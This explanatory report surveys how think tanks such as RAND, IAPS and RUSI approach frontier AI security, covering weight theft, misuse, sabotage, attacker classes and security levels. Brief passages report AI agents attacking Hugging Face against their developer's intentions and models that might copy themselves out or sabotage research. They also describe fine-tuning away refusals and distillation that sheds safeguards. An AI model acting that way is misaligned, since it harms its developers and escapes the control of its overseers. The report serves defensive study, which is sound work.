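# How policy research organisations approach security for frontier AI models

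## Model weights, the threats to them, and the organisations that study them

Security for frontier AI models means stopping people from stealing, misusing or sabotaging the most advanced AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build those systems and guard them with their own security staff. Outside these companies, policy research organisations (think tanks, institutes and non-profits) study the problem and publish advice they cannot enforce.

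*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* uses a deliberately wider definition that includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a company's model can qualify even if it trails the leader's. Under either definition, a frontier model may no longer be one a year later.

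### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of calculations its designers settle before training, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. When someone types a prompt, software converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights over many layers, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which engineers call inference. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training on an enormous body of text gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The finished model's abilities, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in a program, depend on the values of its weights.

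Those values cost far more to produce than to use, and most of the security problem follows from that gap. RAND cites reported training costs, excluding salaries and research, of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, and a thief could generate a million tokens, enough for several long books, for under five dollars. These models are old, but the argument depends only on the ratio of training cost to inference cost.

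Besides the weights, a thief needs chips for inference and knowledge of the architecture. The architecture is a far smaller secret, which an engineer could memorise, and RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND authors, was a little more cautious in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that the weights do not always reveal the architecture completely and that the thief needs some skill in machine learning, but he thought these obstacles minor next to the cost of producing the weights. The thief also has to own or rent a cluster of specialised hardware, because weights that run to terabytes do not fit on a single chip. The low price per token hides this requirement, which would stop most hobbyists but not a state.

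The thief can also avoid or remove the company's safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish a model, the trained artefact, from a system, which results when a company adds a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The filters that block requests and the monitoring that flags suspicious accounts belong to the system and run on the company's computers, so a thief who takes the model leaves them behind. Companies also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and this tendency is copied with the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, here ones in which it complies). Nevo treated this as settled knowledge when he explained why guardrails offer little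 protection after a theft.

The company also cannot get the weights back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the damage fades as better models overtake the stolen one. Nevo said it depends on the thief's motive. A stolen model loses value with age for a country trying to catch up economically, though the theft might still give it years of progress. But if someone wants to use the model to do something terrible, it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later.

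### Theft, misuse and sabotage

The literature covers three harms. Theft is unauthorised copying, especially of the weights. Misuse is using a model's abilities to hurt people, whether through a stolen copy or ordinary customer access. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model or the facilities it depends on.

Security engineers usually sort their goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets all three as objectives for the critical assets of AI companies. Theft is a failure of confidentiality. Sabotage is a failure of integrity when an attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns something its makers never intended, and a failure of availability when the attacker knocks out a data centre. Misuse need not involve any of these failures. For example, a criminal with a paid account who persuades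 a model to write ransomware does not affect the model's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

A defence against one of these harms may be useless against another. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how much data can leave the sealed part of the network that holds the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would keep a thief from getting them out even after other defences had failed. It would not help a data centre that had lost power, or stop a criminal from misusing the model through a paid account.

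Public evidence for the three threats is uneven. On misuse, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and that fairly unskilled criminals were developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. On theft, Harris and Harris (2025) make the boldest claim. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they report that insiders at AI companies told them state actors regularly steal the weights of leading models. The insiders are anonymous, and the public cases cited in support (phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, a cryptographic key that hackers obtained from Microsoft) are real security failures, but none is a theft of weights. On sabotage, Harris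 and Harris cite a former special forces operator who estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris redacted the method at their sources' request, so readers cannot check the estimate.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meserole objects to unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale because the student gains the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. The result is much like that of theft, although nobody has touched the weights. The harms can also come in sequence. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China copies what it needs from an American company close to a breakthrough,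 then quietly sabotages the company's further work.

Researchers have recently begun to treat AI systems themselves as possible attackers. The think tank IAPS calls the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems or sabotage research as a form of insider threat, the term for harm by someone with legitimate access. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat, but they expect the defences against hostile states to cover much of it.

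### Who does the research

The organisations differ in what they publish and in how close they are to the companies. Their descriptions of themselves are a reasonable starting point if checked against their work.

RAND, a large American research institute, describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. It typically publishes long, peer-reviewed studies. Its 2024 report on weights followed an interim version in 2023, drew on interviews with 32 experts, and was reviewed by a researcher from another think tank. The report lists 38 attack methods, five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection. RAND also publishes engineering designs, such as *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes running models in a type of facility that protects the weights with strict partitions and one-way data links.

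The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works faster and on a smaller scale. Its founding statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, promises both deep research and quick briefings for decision-makers, some of them not public. Its published work fits that description. It includes memos on distillation and on the Hugging Face incident, reactions to a White House executive order, a proposed format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, and replies to official consultations, such as its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), which it sent to the White House science office. The founding statement gives IAPS's mission as reducing the risks of advanced AI, whereas its current home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, mentions innovation before risks, offering to help policymakers and industry "protect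 innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities".

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London is a defence think tank and registered charity that describes itself as "independent" and "non-partisan" in its *Ethics Statement*. RUSI's *Our Purpose* puts most emphasis on its ability to bring people together, and its work on AI fits that description. Its *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* gathered company staff, independent testers and security specialists in closed meetings. Hurel and colleagues then published a paper, based on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, on how outsiders can test a model without increasing the risk of a leak. Google sponsored the project and had staff among the members, which bears on RUSI's description of itself as independent.

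The SL5 Task Force, to which Thiergart and colleagues belong, calls itself a non-profit cross-industry effort. It aims to make Security Level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. This is the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The task force's main output is a specification that adapts NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to AI companies. The work is cross-industry, as about a hundred technical participants include security engineers from the leading AI companies, and the acknowledgements name the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic. The specification is called a standard, but this is premature because its title page labels it a preliminary draft, version 0.1.

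Gladstone AI is a company that says it wrote the first AI safety and security action plan commissioned by the US government, a 280-page document for the State Department, and that it supplies software to the US Air Force (Gladstone AI, 2024). It writes for officials and briefs them in person. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris recalls briefing people as senior as cabinet secretaries. The 2025 report by Harris and Harris reads quite differently from a RAND study. It makes the case that the United States must secure its AI work before China steals or cripples it, drawing on more than 100 interviews and a visit to a data centre with former special forces soldiers.

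The Frontier Model Forum publishes on the same questions but is not independent. By its own account, it is an "industry-supported non-profit" whose member companies fund it and fill its operating board. Meserole, its executive director, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The Forum's *Publications* list consists of issue briefs, such as "Foundational Security Practices" from July 2024, and technical reports. The Forum also runs a private channel through which members warn each other of threats. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, which include the Forum's, before building new ones.

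### What they lack, and how the work proceeds

None of these bodies can compel a company to do anything, so their advice takes effect only when a company adopts it or a government writes it into a rule or a contract. When RAND (2024) announced its study, it said the five levels were guidelines, not requirements or part of a compliance regime.

Most of them also lack a direct view of what happens inside the companies. RAND came fairly close, since 14 of its 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and four more had experience at such organisations, but interviews are less direct than inspections, and RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who says that companies try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. The SL5 Task Force and the Forum include company staff in their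 work, so they learn more but are less independent of the companies their advice concerns.

Secret intelligence is even harder to obtain. Harris and Harris argue that hostile states' methods are more advanced than AI companies or data centre operators can know, and outside researchers are hardly better placed to find out. RAND listed a few attack methods without public evidence because several experts testified that states had used them. This is reasonable for defenders, who would rather prepare for too many attacks than too few, but readers must take those entries on trust. Researchers who learn the details often cannot publish them, as the redacted passages in the Gladstone report show.

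The research follows a rough order, though no single organisation covers all of it. Researchers first choose what to protect and rate the ways an attacker could reach it. They use the ratings to define levels of protection, and the levels to set controls, which are safeguards specific enough for a company to install and an auditor to check. Outsiders then need a way to find out whether a company has done what it claims, and governments need proposals for cases where voluntary effort falls short. RAND's report covers the steps up to the levels of protection. Thiergart and colleagues write controls for the highest level, Hurel and colleagues work on the terms of outside testing, and IAPS writes much of its work for the officials who decide on rules.

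RAND limited its study to the theft of weights and explicitly excluded integrity, availability and misuse through legitimate access. A law that adopted RAND's levels as its whole definition of good security would therefore cover theft but not sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues kept RAND's "SL5" label but widened the goals to include integrity and availability, so the term already means something different in the two documents.

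## Deciding what to protect and rating the ways it could be stolen

An AI company owns many things that someone might steal or damage, including model weights, source code, training data, research notes and data centres. A security study has to choose among them, because how dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker wants. A break-in at the payroll office, for example, threatens the model only if it gives the attacker something that helps them reach it, such as the name of an engineer with heavy debts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study introduced above, focuses on the weights. It sorts possible attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and estimates each class's chance of success with each one.

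### Why start with the weights

RAND (2024) gave two reasons for focusing on the weights, one concerning the thief and one concerning the defender. For a thief, the weights contain the result of everything the company spent on the model. By the estimates RAND cites, training GPT-4 took as much computing as one graphics chip could do in thousands of years, and its training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. The company's improvements in technique also went into the model. A thief who copies the training data still has to pay for the computing, and one who learns the techniques still needs both the data and the computing. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without any of this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a later research agenda, likewise describes the weights as the end product of the whole investment.

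A model's weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. Because the weights are large, copying them takes time and the company can watch for it, which is not true of the architecture. Most people who use the model, inside or outside the company, need only its answers, so the company can put the weights behind an interface that never reveals them. It can't do the same with the architecture, because the researchers who improve it and the engineers who speed it up have to know it. Training data is hard to keep exclusive because companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

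Although weights are easier to protect than other assets, *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting them from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Choosing assets partly because a company can guard them may also lead the study to pass over a valuable secret only because it is mostly in people's heads and therefore hard to guard.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that RAND states. The first is that frontier models are very large and will grow. If a small model matched a large one, a thief could copy it faster and the company would be less likely to notice. The second is that customers need online access to the model at almost any hour, so the company cannot disconnect the computers that hold it. RAND excluded models whose weights are not worth securing, including any that a company has already published.

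As the previous section noted, RAND also left out integrity, availability and misuse through legitimate access. The biggest omission within confidentiality is research ideas. A rival who learns how a company trains its models could build a comparable model without access to the weights, a problem RAND studied separately in 2026. The list of attacks also omits the poisoning of training data, which is seldom a step in stealing weights. In 2026 AI agents became attackers, most visibly in the hack covered in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), and RAND's scheme has no place for an attacker that is also the model being protected.

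### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sorted operations into classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources an attacker can spend on a single operation. Each class in the table below sets a rough upper limit on those resources, so an operation belongs to the lowest class whose limit covers it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
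| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
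| OC3 (insiders) | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state power to intercept communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states |

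The classes describe operations, so one country can run operations in more than one class. RAND estimates that the strongest states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that counted 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011. Only a handful of operations get the people and money of OC5. A company should therefore ask whether China would make stealing this particular model one of its few top priorities, rather than whether China is an OC5 attacker. The answer may change as models become more valuable.

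The budgets cover only the operation itself, not the infrastructure listed in the next column. This matters because security professionals often estimate the danger of an attack from its price, such as the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop a way of breaking into a popular web browser. RAND points out that a state that already owns such a tool can reuse it for much less. A company that compared its security budget with the $10 million in the OC4 row would be counting only a small part of what it faces.

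OC3 is an awkward class because it covers both a senior researcher with no hacking skill or money and a criminal syndicate that can spend a million dollars. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. But a scale with one dimension cannot separate skill from access, so two companies may both say they are preparing for OC3 when one is worried about its own staff and the other about ransomware gangs. Each class is also defined to include every capacity of the classes below it. This is a reasonable simplification for a state that can recruit an insider, but the scheme has no separate class for a state working with an insider, which may be the combination that worries defenders most.

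### Thirty-eight ways in

The list came from published work and RAND's interviews with 32 people: 18 with experience at frontier AI companies, six government national security specialists, six prominent figures in the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND's conclusion gives the number as 31, but the groups in the methods chapter add up to 32.

RAND admitted an attack vector to the list if it met any of these conditions:

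- RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although no public evidence existed.

RAND deliberately set a low bar for including an attack vector, and the strength of the evidence varies. The public evidence for the most common attacks is overwhelming. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The evidence for a small number of advanced state techniques is testimony, and for the few vectors without direct evidence RAND offered analogous cases. Readers can judge how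 well supported an entry is by checking which condition it met.

RAND grouped the 38 vectors into nine categories:

- **Running unauthorised code** means making a company's computers carry out an attacker's instructions, usually through a flaw in software.
- **Compromising existing credentials** means getting hold of genuine logins, or stretching the permissions that come with them.
- **Undermining the access control system** means defeating the login and encryption systems themselves.
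- **Bypassing the primary security system** means finding a copy or an entrance that the main defences do not cover.
- **AI-specific attacks** go through machine-learning software or through the model's own answers.
- **Nontrivial access to data or networks** covers eavesdropping and reaching computers that have no outside connection.
- **Unauthorised physical access** runs from sneaking into a building to a military takeover.
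- **Supply chain attacks** go through the companies that provide software, equipment or services.
- **Human intelligence** means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

RAND calls its count of 38 attack vectors approximate. It says that the categories exist mainly to help the reader and that some overlap considerably, so the exact number matters little. Dividing the vectors more finely would lengthen the list without identifying any new danger. RAND also chose not to use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, because its terminology would have put off readers outside the security industry. As a result, a company whose records follow ATT&CK has to translate them before comparing them with RAND's list.

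### How the experts scored them

RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The researchers collected estimates, worked out tentative scores, showed these to the experts for correction, and then held in-person workshops where experts debated them. They discarded any opinion that the evidence clearly contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not carry out an attack they had already carried out several times.

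Some experts gave a number, while others gave a range or only a comment. Each published score is therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a true average. Another team would find it hard to repeat the exercise and get the same table, because no formula connects the answers to the scores.

Another weakness is that most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they thought were wrong. An expert's silence about any of the 190 scores (38 vectors for each of five classes) could mean agreement, ignorance or lack of time. The researchers' tentative scores therefore probably influenced the final ones more than the phrase "expert opinion" suggests. RAND gives no range for any score and doesn't say how many opinions it is based on.

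The table below shows how many vectors in each category Nevo and colleagues scored above 1, the point at which they treat an attack as feasible.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
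| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **All** | **38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | **38** |

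Even amateurs have a realistic chance of success with every attack on credentials. The number of feasible vectors rises most between OC2 and OC3, where the budget increases a hundredfold and insiders become involved. After that, the number grows more slowly, but the scores keep rising. For attacks by the strongest states, 20 of the 38 vectors have the top score.

A company that has prepared only for criminals and insiders would miss the attack vectors that score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and more than 1 for attackers above that level. The RAND report puts their number at eight in its main text and describes about a dozen vectors as beyond nonstate attackers in its summary, but counting from the scores gives nine. These small differences do not affect the argument, but they are a reason to count from the scores when quoting the report.

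### What a score means

These numbers are the chances that a single attack succeeds. RAND told its experts to count an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights. RAND's announcement of the study gives the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, where an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance and the most capable states more than 80 per cent. A state's chance of stealing the weights can be lower, because a theft may take several such steps. If it takes three, and each has an 80 per cent chance regardless of the earlier steps, the whole chain works about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

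The imagined victim is an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security, which puts it at the first of RAND's five security levels. The leading AI companies are better defended. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The scores therefore probably overstate how easily an attacker would get into one of these companies by a common route. For attacks aimed at a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND instead asked the experts to assume that the victim had that defence.

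A score also combines judgments about whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. Military takeover gets only a 2 even for the strongest states. They have the soldiers, so the low score presumably reflects reluctance or the difficulty of getting the weights out intact, but the score doesn't show which. Attackers should be more willing to steal more valuable models, so some scores should rise as models become more valuable, even if no attacker learns anything new.

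Most important, a score describes one operation. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations are likely. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so at least one succeeds about 89 per cent of the time.

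RAND gives a score of 1, which it describes as likely infeasible, to attack vectors with up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Differences within that range become large when attempts are repeated. Ten attempts with a 5 per cent chance each have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with about 10 per cent for ten attempts with a 1 per cent chance each. A hundred attempts at 1 per cent raise the figure to 63 per cent. A vector with a score of 1 may therefore be a negligible danger or almost certain to succeed over a few years, and the score does not show which.

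The formula assumes that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, which is often false. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success because one company in five has a particular weakness and the attack always works on those. Ten attempts on ten different companies then have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, but ten attempts on the same company have a 20 per cent chance, because repeating the attack doesn't help if the company lacks the weakness. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders, though an attacker can learn from a failure and return with a different method. The 89 per cent figure is best treated as a warning not to regard a low score as safe, and is most accurate when the attempts come from different attackers using different methods.

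### A worked example

An October 2026 case shows how an analyst would apply the scheme and where it becomes difficult. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio using a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign power.

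If the allegation is true, the attacker belongs to OC3, because an employee is an insider whatever his budget. The attack vector is harder to classify. An analyst could file the case under eavesdropping, which Nevo and colleagues scored 2 for OC3 (an estimated 20 to 40 per cent chance of success), or under the planting of portable devices, which they scored 4 (60 to 80 per cent).

An attack's rating also depends on which asset the analyst chose to protect before looking at any attacks. A microphone in a conference room can record plans and ideas but cannot copy terabytes of model weights. Under RAND's definition, the recording succeeds only if it helps the listener get closer to the weights, for instance by revealing who has access to them. An analyst who had chosen to protect research ideas might call the same recording a complete success.

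### Where the experts disagreed

RAND found that experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, and defeating or bypassing access controls. Their opinions varied widely on eavesdropping and disconnected networks, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND suggests that academics study these methods less and that fewer attackers use them. Most experts agreed that little was known about attacks specific to AI. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that companies should work hard to reduce it.

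The experts also agreed much more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about the state operations of OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attacks, which are the newest part of the study and the part a company most needs. RAND says that most security professionals already know how criminals get into companies, so an AI company might use the list to learn which additional attacks to expect from a state. Of the nine vectors that only OC4 and OC5 attackers can realistically use, seven belong to the categories on which opinions varied most, and an eighth is an AI-specific attack, a type the experts were unsure about.

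A single score also hides how the experts disagree. If half of them put an attack at 10 per cent and half at 90 per cent, the midpoint is 50 per cent, a score of 3, which none of them believes. A company should buy a moderate defence against a real 50 per cent risk, but if the panel is split, it should find out why before spending anything, because one half may have seen the attack happen. According to RAND, opinions varied particularly widely on two state-level techniques, yet the table presents both in the same form as every other vector.

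RAND could have published a range, or the number of experts who commented, next to each score. The table would have been longer and less tidy, but much more informative.

### Attacks that nobody has seen

RAND gives several reasons why its scores may be too low. The main one is that the public record covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A study that counted only known cases would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers more than the weak ones, whose ransomware is obvious to its victims.

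RAND relied on people who had seen secret evidence, which is probably the best an outside organisation can do. But only six of the 32 experts were government security specialists, and they could not show the others what they had seen, so the rest had to decide how far to trust them. Some of the disagreement about states may come from this difference in information rather than from a dispute about the facts both sides could see.

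There are other reasons to expect underestimates. States may have techniques unknown to outsiders, and RAND lists many cases in which a state developed a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else found it. RAND also assumed a foreign government working in secret. The scores do not cover the much harder problem facing a company whose own government is willing to use police or spies against domestic firms.

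Some of the errors overstate the risk, although RAND gives more attention to those that understate it. The scores assume a poorly defended victim. They also assume the most capable attacker in each class, so they overstate what a typical one could do. An attack counts as successful if it completes one step, even if nothing is stolen. Most of the experts deal with attacks for a living, which may make attacks seem likelier to them. It is hard to say whether the overstatements and understatements cancel out. Anyone using the scores to justify a budget should first adjust them for the company in question.

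### Scores that go out of date

Nevo and colleagues estimated feasibility as of 2024 and marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly. These were the five AI-specific ones and two ways of obtaining logins. Distillation, one of the seven, looks more practical than it did. No class below OC5 scored more than 2 for it in 2024, but in September 2026 three US agencies said six China-based companies had used it on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

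Vectors other than the seven marked ones have also changed, including finding flaws in software. In July 2026, three researchers from a small security firm used this method, with help from a rival company's AI model, to get into the accounts of some OpenAI users, including some of its own employees. They did it to show OpenAI where it was weak, and it took them less than three days. One of them told CBS News, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, that the job would have taken him two to three months without the model. The researchers were experienced professionals, and they reached accounts, not weights.

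The case also complicates RAND's attacker classes, which are defined partly by working time. Two to three months of one expert's labour is more than an OC2 operation allows, while less than three days is closer to the time RAND gives an amateur. If AI models keep reducing the labour an attack needs, an attacker who fits a definition such as "one person for several weeks" will become steadily more dangerous, and the scores for OC1 and OC2 will be the first to become too low. An analyst using the table now should rescore at least the attacks that depend mainly on skilled labour. Attacks that depend on physical presence, or on persuading someone to betray their employer, have probably changed less.

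### What thieves have actually taken

There are very few real thefts to test such scores against. The leaks at Meta and Mistral, mentioned in the previous section, did not need a sophisticated break-in. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND's scheme covers such cases, because it lists both access that the company approved and suppliers or partners who hold sensitive information. But these leaks are poor evidence of how well a company can protect weights that it keeps to itself.

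The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts for governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It did record other breaches at AI companies and doubts that companies could hold off the strongest attackers. The finding on theft is compatible with the leaks RAND described if "theft" means taking weights from a company that was trying to keep them secret. The Financial Times report of December 2026 does not appear to change this finding, since ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of it in Hebrew, says it contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

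No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, but insiders told Harris and Harris that states regularly steal them. If they are right, the thefts have stayed secret. How reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has stolen a leading model and that none has. If a theft had an 80 per cent chance of coming to light, the lack of a confirmed case should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. The experts' testimony about undisclosed state attacks suggests that 10 per cent is nearer the truth for states. For criminals, 80 per cent is more plausible, because someone who steals a model for money has to sell it, ransom it or use it.

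The record is therefore too thin to check whether attacks with a score of 4 succeed 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Security firms break into ordinary companies at their request, and RAND's imagined victim is an ordinary company, so the results of these tests could show whether the scores for the lower classes, OC1 to OC3, are about right. Nobody can commission an OC5 operation in the same way, so the scores for the strongest states will still depend on the judgement of a few people who cannot say everything they know.

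## Turning attackers into five security levels

A company can learn from a feasibility score how likely an attack is to work, but not what to do about it. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers in OC3, the class of criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. For each level, RAND also wrote a benchmark that lists the minimum measures it thinks a system needs to reach that level.

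A security level is an outcome (attackers of a certain class fail), and its benchmark is an informed guess about how to achieve it. A company could therefore reach SL3 through measures the benchmark doesn't list, or implement every measure it does list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang.

The claim made for each level gets weaker as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states. People who use the labels often drop these qualifications. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, described SL5 as being the priority target of a state's hackers. This shorthand describes the attacker rather than the protection, and a company can be a state's top target while its protection is at SL1.

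### The assignment rule

RAND collected possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its interviews, and then had to decide where each one belonged. Its rule has three steps:

1. Identify the attack vector that the measure blocks.
2. Find the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on that vector.
3. Put the measure in the level with the same number.

In other words, a measure enters at the first level whose attackers have better than about a one-in-five chance.

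The table below applies the rule to six vectors, using the scores from Nevo and colleagues. RAND's tables do not pair measures with vectors, so the pairings in the last column are based on each measure's purpose.

| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Level under the rule | Where matching measures first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | SL1 | SL1: staff training, second login factor |
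| Additional, less secure copies of data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | SL1 | SL2: searches for stray copies |
| Planting of portable devices | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | SL1 | SL2: training not to plug in unknown devices |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | SL3 | SL3: insider-threat programme |
| Model distillation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | SL3 | SL3: blocking of suspicious queries |
| Side channels (such as leaked radio signals) | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | SL4 | SL4: shielding against the simplest of these attacks |

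Bribery follows the rule. Amateurs and lone professionals have little chance of buying an employee's help, so the programme against it starts at SL3. Stray copies and planted devices are exceptions, because the measures against them appear one level later than the scores imply. RAND explains that the scores informed its choices but did not settle them. The researchers also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs, and they resolved conflicting advice by compromise, so the benchmarks cannot be rebuilt from the scores alone.

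The rule is also all-or-nothing, so it treats a score of 2 like a score of 5, although criminals do much better than amateurs at many of the same attacks. RAND deals with this by repeating some measures in stricter forms. At SL1, the company installs software updates on its devices within two weeks. At SL2, staff devices must get security updates within seven days, and at SL3 they must get critical ones within two days. A password needs eight characters at SL1. At SL2 it must be random enough to take about a billion billion guesses to crack, and at SL4 it must take vastly more.

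The bottom of the scale seems contradictory. SL1 should probably stop amateurs, yet the scores give an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with social engineering against a victim that already has SL1 protection. Both claims can hold only because a scored success is one step of several. An amateur with even odds at each of three steps would complete the theft about one time in eight. If a company leaves its weights one step from the internet, the SL1 measures would not give it SL1 security. RAND calls SL1 insufficient for reliable protection against anyone but the most trivial attackers.

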